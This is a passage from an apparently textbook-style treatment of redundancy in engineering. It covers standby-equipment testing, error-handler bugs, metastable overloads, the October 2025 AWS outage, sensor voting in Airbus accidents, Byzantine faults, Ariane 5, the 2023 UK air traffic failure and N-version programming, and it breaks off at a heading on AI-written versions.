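A generator with λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour develops a fault about once in 11 years. If its owner tests it once a year, T is 8,760 hours and the average unavailability is about 4%, so the generator will fail to start in roughly one emergency in 23. Monthly testing reduces the average unavailability to about 0.4%.

These numbers assume that each test reveals every fault. Starting a generator without connecting it to anything does not show whether it can carry a full load. Suppose that the test misses a tenth of the faults, and that these accumulate over a service life of L hours. The average over that life becomes

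0.9 × λT/2 + 0.1 × λL/2

For a life of ten years, the second term is about 4.4%, which brings the total to about 8% with yearly tests and nearly 5% with monthly ones. More frequent testing reduces only the first term. The second depends on whether the person who wrote the test procedure thought of the conditions in a real emergency. Staff on the Norwegian installation whose emergency valves would not close at low pressure had seen nothing in normal operation to make them doubt the valves.

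### Code that runs only after an error

Software's standby equipment includes error handlers, code that runs only when an operation fails. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined how well error handlers work in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported since 2010, read the code, logs and discussions for each, and reproduced 73 of them. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on its classification.

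Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. Such failures should have been rare, since all five systems were designed to survive the loss of individual machines. In 92% of them, the software correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing. Error handling was faulty in only 25% of the other failures.

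Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the whole cluster over a minor error because the programmer had written one drastic response for a broad class of errors. In 2%, the handler was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO". One such handler disabled a production cluster of 4,000 machines. Another 23% involved system-specific mistakes that would have shown up if anyone had run each line of the handler once.

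The remaining 34% were complex bugs, which arose in situations the developers had not anticipated. In one case, a client computer with faulty memory read data from HDFS, found that the data did not match its checksum (a number used to detect corruption), and reported the copy as corrupt. It did the same for the other copies. The central server accepted each report without checking, and when no valid copies seemed to remain, it marked the data as unrecoverable for everyone. HDFS keeps several copies to protect against bad disks, but here all the copies were intact and the fault was in the computer checking them.

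Errors that are handled correctly rarely produce a failure report, so the sample leaves out the successes, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The figures therefore do not show that most error handling is bad. Nearly half of the catastrophic cases also came from one system, HBase. Still, in all but one case, the developers had written code to check for the error, so they knew it could happen. In 58% of the catastrophic failures, a simple check or test would have exposed the fault in how their code responded. Only about a third of the catastrophes involved a situation that nobody had thought of.

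The same study supports the argument about injected faults. Hadoop's developers already had a tool that injected errors into their systems, and Yuan and colleagues think the failures they studied were probably the ones it missed. In many of these failures, an injected error could do damage only after a rare sequence of events. Yuan and colleagues therefore also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches error handlers for the three simplest mistakes. It would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, along with 115 false alarms.

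### Load after the switch

A spare that starts correctly may still be too small for the load it takes over. If n units share a load equally and one fails, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). If two servers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other would have to run at 120%. Five servers can each run at up to 80% and still carry the full load after one fails.

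A failover can spread a failure when the remaining units cannot absorb the load. Huang and colleagues describe a case in Azure's storage service where one server was almost full, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that distributed the data. The manager kept sending the server data until it crashed and rebooted. Rebooting did not free any space, so the server kept crashing until a detector classified it as beyond repair and removed it. Removal is a reasonable response to one broken machine, but here space was short across the system, so the other servers had to take more data and some of them filled up and crashed in the same way.

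Users and programs add to the load by retrying failed requests. If every failed request is retried twice, an overloaded service receives up to three times its normal traffic when it can handle the least. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave the name metastable failure to an overload that persists after its trigger has ended. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens. As load rises or capacity falls, a system passes from a stable state, where it recovers from a disturbance by itself, into a vulnerable one, where it still works normally but a large enough disturbance will start a loop that keeps it overloaded.

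A cache can create such a loop. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles nine requests out of ten. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache loses its contents while traffic is at 2,000, the database receives almost seven times what it can handle, and most requests time out. The application puts an answer in the cache only after the database has returned it, so the cache stays nearly empty. The overload continues even after operators repair whatever emptied the cache. To end it, they have to cut traffic to a level the database can handle and let the cache refill. Operators often accept the risk of this overload because a database large enough to cope without the cache would cost far more.

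In slides on the 2022 study, Huang (2022) reports that a search of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 metastable failures. They most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Companies choose which incidents to report publicly, so the count does not show how common such failures are.

Bronson and colleagues call metastable failures black swans, outliers that nothing in the past points to and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), praised their paper but thought it overstated how new these failures were, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research know such problems well. Both views can be right. Engineers know the general pattern well enough to look for it, but they may still miss a particular loop because it can involve several programs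 that different teams maintain and that each behave sensibly on their own. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrates this on a simple example. Such a model can only predict a failure if the engineer who builds it includes the interaction that causes it.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

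AWS rents computing services to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage in its Northern Virginia region disrupted many of those services for more than fourteen hours. The outage began in redundant software meant to keep a database service reachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes the sequence in detail, with times in Pacific time.

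Programs reach the database service, DynamoDB, through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. The machines change constantly, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan listing which machines should receive traffic, and another, the DNS Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in three Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

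Late on 19 October, one Enactor (A) picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. Unusual delays then forced A to keep retrying some of its updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor (B) quickly applied one of them everywhere. B then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At about the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced B's new plan with its own old one, because it had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date. B's clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every address from the record.

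At 11:48 p.m. DynamoDB became unreachable under its normal name because programs could no longer get an address for its machines. The machines themselves were not at fault. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m.

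The redundancy was part of the cause, because this sequence needed two Enactors working on the same record at different speeds. A single Enactor would have avoided it but left the service without updates whenever its zone failed. The three Enactors were in different places but wrote to one shared record, and the check that protected the record was designed on the assumption that applying a plan takes little time. Customers who kept replicas of their tables in other regions could still use them, though the replicas fell behind the tables in Virginia.

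The outage continued for almost another twelve hours after the DNS record was repaired. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that holds a lease on each physical server and confirms it every few minutes. The confirmation depends on DynamoDB. During the night the leases gradually expired, and EC2 cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. At 2:25 a.m. the program began to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure, since the retries kept the overload going after the trigger had ended.

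AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers tried several measures, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. The restarts cleared the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

The next bottleneck was the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines. It had a large backlog, so new machines started without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, have a health-check system that removes unhealthy machines from service. This system was bringing new machines into use before their network settings had arrived, so its checks could fail even when the machines were healthy. Machines went in and out of service as their results alternated between failed and healthy. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays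 triggered automatic failovers that removed whole zones' worth of capacity from some load balancers. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic failover. The healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

A smaller failure the same night shows that even a well-designed fallback may handle only some kinds of failure. AWS's customer support website failed over to another region, as intended. It was also designed to bypass the subsystem that supplies account information if requests to that subsystem failed. Instead, the subsystem returned invalid information, and the website blocked legitimate customers. The accelerometer on the Boeing 777 near Perth had caused trouble in the same way, by producing a wrong signal when the designers expected no signal.

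AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing error and add further checks against wrong plans. It also announced a test suite for the lease-recovery process, a limit on incoming work based on queue length, and a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. The correction to the Enactors prevents one known sequence of events, while the limit on removals applies whatever caused the health checks to fail. With that limit, however, a load balancer may keep some broken machines in service.

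## Voting among redundant sensors and computers

The AWS support website blocked legitimate customers because its designers had planned for a subsystem that stopped responding but not for one that returned wrong results. Voting is the usual defence against wrong results because it compares the outputs of several units instead of only checking whether each one responds.

### How voters choose

A majority voter passes on whichever output most of the units share. This suits identical computers with identical inputs, because their outputs should match bit for bit. Sensors never match exactly, so aircraft designers often use a median voter, which passes on the middle one of three readings. If one sensor is wrong, however badly, the middle reading still comes from a healthy sensor or lies between the readings of two healthy ones. The median can be right even with two bad sensors, if one reads too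 high and the other too low. For example, if the readings are 4, 8 and 30 and only the 8 is right, the median is 8.

A comparison voter checks two channels against each other and stops using both if they disagree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes such a comparison on the Airbus A330. Each flight control computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which calculates where they should be. If the two differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer stops performing that function and another computer takes over.

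The threshold and the delay are both compromises. Healthy sensors differ a little because of where they sit on the fuselage, and may differ a lot for a moment in a gust, so a tight threshold or a short delay makes the voter discard healthy sensors. A loose threshold or a long delay lets it use bad data.

All these voters are reliable only if faulty channels are in the minority, their outputs differ from those of the healthy channels, and each channel sends the same value to every receiver. A majority vote among separately written programs or among AI models depends on similar conditions.

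Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Sensors 1 and 2 stick at 4° in cruise, and the aircraft then slows down, which requires a larger angle. The voter uses the median and discards any sensor that differs from it by more than 3°.

| True angle | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Value used | What the voter does |
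|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | Accepts all three |
| 6° | 4° | 4° | 6° | 4° | Accepts all three |
| 8° | 4° | 4° | 8° | 4° | Discards sensor 3 |
| 14° | 4° | 4° | (14°, discarded) | 4° | Accepts sensors 1 and 2 |

After the voter discards sensor 3, the two stuck sensors agree perfectly, so no later comparison reveals the mistake. A protection that lowers the nose at 12° would never act. If only sensor 1 had stuck, the median at a true angle of 8° would have been 8°, and the voter would have correctly discarded sensor 1.

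### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

An Airbus A320 met almost exactly these conditions on 27 November 2008. Two XL Airways Germany pilots took off from Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two investigators from the BEA, the French air accident authority, traces the accident to a rinse three days earlier. Workers had washed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered two of the three.

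The BEA published its full findings in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). According to the extracts reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, the water froze within about two minutes during the cruise and held the sensors at 4.2° and 3.8°, both correct values for cruise. The sensors probably agreed so closely because they froze in steady flight, when both would stick near the same angle. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning of the blockage.

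The pilots intended to check the protection that stops the aircraft from stalling. Airbus's programme for such flights puts this check at 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000 feet, during the approach. They reduced thrust and waited for the protection to act. It could not, because two sensors were still giving readings from cruise. The same readings made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays too low.

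The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle, so sensor 3 was working. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. After a change of control mode, the stabiliser could be moved only by hand, and nobody moved it. The nose rose to 57°, the captain lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

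One comparison on the aircraft had detected a problem. A computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, which brought up a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison worked because fuel consumption does not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors. To use it to protect the aircraft, somebody would have had to connect a message about weight with frozen sensors.

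The same kind of failure happened again on 5 November 2014, when an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain, pitched down because two sensors had frozen at an angle too high for its speed. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a flight control computer then rejected data from the third sensor, which had not frozen, because it differed from the other two. The pilots had to keep the sidestick well back to hold the aircraft level. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that a technician on the ground first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which had the working sensor, but this did not help. He later worked out that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and the crew switched off unit 2. With no two units agreeing, the flight control system changed to a simpler mode without the protection, and the pilots no longer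 had to hold the stick back.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, seven weeks before the Perpignan accident, a single faulty unit defeated the voting arrangement on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements. Unit 1 began to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, and marked the air data as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but could not establish what triggered the error.

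For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three units. Airbus had avoided the median for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage and sensor 1 was on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. Something similar happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares the system. The early design, taken from the A320, rejected a correct sensor 1 because sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong.

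Airbus therefore redesigned the rule. The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. They handled a deviation as follows:

1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers stopped using the current readings and kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
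3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the average of the current readings once without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast it could change.

If one short spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended, the computers accepted the second spike as genuine. A single spike did no harm because it ended before the computers checked again. If a sensor stuck at a wrong value, the computers rejected it after one second.

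At 12:42 p.m. local time, sensor 2 showed 2.3° and unit 1 sent 50.6°, so the computers used an average of about 26°, although the median of the three was still about 2.3°. Two protections against a dangerously high angle moved the elevators by a total of 10°, and the nose dropped. Airbus simulations indicated that the second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the waiting period. But a limit on how fast the value could change, which normally softened the effect of bad data, slowed its return to the correct angle. The protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect.

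The movement threw most people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew members. Twelve people had serious injuries.

The command and monitoring channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spikes affected them differently. The comparison between the channels detected this, and the computer in charge gave up control of the elevators. Another computer took over, but it used the same rule and received data from the same faulty unit. Less than three minutes after the first drop, it pitched the aircraft down again, though less steeply. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

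Airbus had known that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience each flight had very few. Its safety assessment identified only one way wrong angle data could force the nose down, which was if two units were wrong together. Using the unit manufacturers' failure analyses, Airbus put the probability of this below one in a billion per flight hour. It had identified the same scenario for the A320's earlier design. The rinse at Perpignan shows the weakness of such a probability calculation, because it carelessly disabled two sensors whose internal faults might well have been independent.

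Airbus later changed the A330's rule. According to ATSB (2011), wrong data from any one unit could not affect the new rule. This removes the weakness that flight 72 exposed, but such a rule may still fail when two units agree on a wrong value.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic, and its voters detected the problem. The aircraft measured airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. The BEA concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked them. The probes were heated, but the heating could not melt the crystals if their concentration was high enough.

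The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the others, they rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two also disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to a simpler mode, alternate law, which no longer prevented a stall. They also switched to this mode if the speed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second. This last check can reveal a fault even when all three probes agree, because an airliner cannot lose speed that fast in normal flight.

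At 2:10 a.m. UTC the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. It was reasonable for the system not to choose among untrustworthy readings, but this made the two copilots the fallback without advance notice. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about ten minutes earlier.

According to the BEA, each copilot had done one simulator exercise with unreliable airspeed, in December 2008 and February 2009. Their original training on the A320 had not included one. The copilot at the controls, who had 807 hours on the aircraft type, raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and did not recognise the stall that followed.

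The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed speeds agreed again. By then the stall warning was sounding and the pilot was still pulling the nose up. The warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which could have helped, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea just over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

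### Byzantine faults

In each of these accidents, the computers received much the same data from a given sensor. A component with a Byzantine fault instead sends different data to different recipients, which can make a vote fail even when only one component is faulty. Suppose that computers A, B and C exchange votes on whether to shut down an engine. A votes "yes" and B votes "no". C is faulty and sends "yes" to A but "no" to B. A counts two votes for shutting down, B counts two against, and the two healthy computers act differently although both have counted correctly.

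*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem as a group of generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. It proves that, without signed messages, tolerating f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 participants, which means four for one fault and seven for two. An ordinary majority vote needs only 2f + 1, provided that everyone sees the same votes.

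The argument that three are too few uses one source, S, and two receivers, A and B. The receivers can tell each other what S sent. A method has to ensure that healthy receivers settle on the same value, and that this is the value S sent if S is healthy.

Suppose S is healthy and sends "up" to both receivers, but B is faulty and reports to A that it received "down". A must settle on "up", because a healthy source sent it. Now suppose S is faulty and sends "up" to A and "down" to B. B is healthy and correctly reports to A that it received "down". A has the same messages as before, so it must again settle on "up". By the same reasoning with the receivers swapped, B must settle on "down". The two healthy receivers disagree, so no method can work.

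The result extends to larger groups. If some method tolerated f faults among 3f participants, three computers could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one fault among three, which is impossible.

With a third receiver, each one passes the value it got from S to the other two and takes the majority of the three values it then has. If S is faulty, all three receivers hold the same three values and so reach the same result. If one receiver is faulty, each healthy receiver still has two correct copies, its own and the other healthy one's. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the need for the extra participant, because B can no longer misreport what S sent.

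*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) explains how a faulty component can give different receivers conflicting values, which many engineers had doubted would happen in real hardware. A digital circuit represents 0 and 1 by low and high voltages, and a damaged transmitter can put out a voltage in between. One receiver then reads 0 and another reads 1. A message sent slightly late can have a similar effect, because it may reach one receiver just before its deadline and another just after.

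They also described an aircraft fleet that came within days of being grounded because of such faults. Its control system had enough redundant units in theory to tolerate two Byzantine faults, but its designers had not made the units exchange and compare what they received. Each fault therefore made two or three supposedly independent units drop out together. The case shows that these faults occur in service, but gives little indication of how often they occur elsewhere.

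### How often voting works

Voting works well against the faults it was designed for, random failures of single units. Suppose each of three sensors fails independently, on average once in 20,000 hours. Each then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on a five-hour flight. Among flights on which at least one sensor fails, a second fails on only about one in 4,000. Even then, the median reading stays correct if the two errors are in opposite directions.

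The service record of the A330 and A340 supports this. ATSB reports that these aircraft flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, with spikes in angle of attack on many flights. It also reports that flight 72 was the only known case in which spikes from one unit forced the nose down. Airbus gave no count of the spikes. If there was one in every 10,000 flight hours, the rule handled about 2,800 of them for each one it mishandled. The fault in unit 1 was also rare, with three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation. The other two, in September 2006 and December 2008, did not cause a pitch-down.

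One event in 28 million hours was within the official limit for that severity, which is about one per ten million hours. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than one per billion hours. If the aircraft had met that target, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been below 3%.

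## Identical and independently written software

Sensors rarely fail at the same moment, but copies of a program can. A program does not wear out, and every copy contains all the original's mistakes from the start. Two copies that receive the same input in the same state make the same mistake, so if one fails, the probability that the other also fails is close to one. The second pitch-down on Qantas flight 72 happened this way.

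A copy of the program can still help if the failure depends on something the two machines do not share, such as the exact timing of messages or what has built up in memory, but it cannot help against an input that breaks the program every time.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, within 40 seconds of the start of its ignition sequence. Its two inertial reference units, which work out a rocket's attitude and velocity from gyroscopes and accelerometers, had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer, and the other ran in parallel, ready to take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for the space the software allowed it.

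The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the unit before launch and, on both rockets, kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this let the launch team restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but its engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. One of the alignment values depended on that velocity, and the software converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. At 36.7 seconds, the value in the backup unit passed this limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor, so the backup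 shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.

The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, and its self-destruct system triggered as designed.

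Shutting down a unit makes sense if its hardware has failed at random and a healthy spare is available. According to the Inquiry Board, the Ariane programme had considered only failures of this kind. The error response therefore switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping.

The engineers had foreseen this type of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor, and left out the other three because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief held on every Ariane 4 flight. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full flight simulations used a software model in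 place of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped both copies of the system that prepares flight data for UK air traffic controllers. The operator, NATS (En Route) Plc (NERL), had put the primary and secondary systems in different rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a four-member panel, reconstructs what happened.

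The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, met all the international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added waypoints to it, as it normally does. The primary system then had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It found the entry point and searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It correctly rejected two waypoints that Eurocontrol had added. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. Deauville was not in the original plan either, but Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code, was. The software treated them as the same place, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

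The primary system raised a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The secondary took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected itself too. This took about 20 seconds. The plan was still at the front of the message system's queue, so whenever engineers restored the connection, the message system sent it again and the software stopped again. The cycle lasted about four hours, until engineers from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, worked out that the plan had to come out of the queue.

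Meanwhile staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour, so NERL had to restrict traffic. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The shutdown protected controllers from bad data, as its designers intended, but the second copy did not keep the service running.

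NERL had anticipated duplicate waypoint names and had specified how the software should handle them. Frequentis Comsoft missed the necessary logic when it wrote the code. Both companies told the panel that testing could not reasonably have found such an unusual combination, which had not occurred in over 15 million flight plans. The panel still expected acceptance tests to check a function that the specification required. That seems fair, because the tester would not have needed to imagine this particular flight.

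NERL also defended the shutdown, saying that stopping was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. That is a good reason to stop the primary system, but not to give the secondary the same plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have ruled this out. Both companies said the secondary was there mainly to cover hardware failures and broken connections.

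### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Instead of running copies that share every mistake, engineers can write the program several times. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in 1978 under the name N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Two programs that disagree cannot form a majority, but two were enough here because both systems had a safe response to disagreement. The aircraft could land without the slat and flap system, and the railway signals turned red.

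Some supporters also hoped to save money. Avizienis suggested that several versions that nobody had formally tested might together be cheaper and more reliable than one carefully tested program. This hope depended on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to examine radar points, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that a common set would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same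 million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from a reference program's.

Individually, the 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. The difference is far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

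The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all affected programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same errors from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a questionnaire, the students also named mostly the same parts of the problem as difficult.

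Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this problem and said that N-version programming might still be useful. Avizienis and several former students nevertheless objected strongly, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where Avizienis worked, had found little overlap. In one of them, the 82 faults that the team removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voter compares only outputs. The UCLA team had not published failure rates for those programs or tested whether the failures were independent.

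Avizienis also blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the UCLA programs whose failure rates had been published, though some of those may have been tested on harder inputs. A NASA experiment provides better evidence because four universities wrote its 20 programs using a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. The researchers again found that failures were not independent. A better method may reduce the overlap in failures, but when Knight and Leveson replied, nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison.

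### Why separate work does not give separate failures

In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains why programmers who work independently can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Their model covers all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it. θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones.

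A program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, its probability of failure is the mean of θ, written E[θ]. Now pick two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows because variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only (E[θ])². The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in this model two separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

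Suppose that 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.5 and the rest have a θ of zero. Then E[θ] is 0.005, and if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, which is 100 times higher. If one program has failed, the input must be among the 1%, so the other fails with probability 0.5.

When three programs decide by majority vote, the probability of failure is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³. In each row of the following table, a single program fails with probability 0.005, but the difficulty is spread differently.

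| Difficult inputs | θ on those inputs | Two programs fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

In the third row, voting brings no benefit. In the last row, most programmers get the difficult inputs wrong, so the majority is wrong more often than a single program. As versions are added, the vote becomes almost certain to fail on every input whose θ is above 0.5. Failures on these inputs remain however many versions there are, as βq does in the beta-factor model. Identical copies are the extreme case, because θ is then either zero or one on every input.

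Estimating θ requires many versions of the same program and a trusted reference to compare them with, and almost no project has these. It also requires inputs like those the program will receive in use. Before Ariane 5 flew, for example, a sample of inputs from Ariane 4 flights would have contained none that overflowed the conversion.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), then

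P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether programs written by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose each method has a θ of 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. If the two methods have no difficult inputs in common, the two programs never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the difficult inputs are the same, the programs fail together with probability 0.005 × 0.5², or 0.00125, which is 50 times the probability if their failures were independent.

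Designers should therefore aim to choose methods that make different parts of the problem difficult, which is a better goal than keeping teams apart. But it is hard to know in advance which methods will do this, and a different programming language may not change how people understand the geometry. The benefit is also impossible to measure for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the failure rates these systems require.

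### Versions written by AI agents

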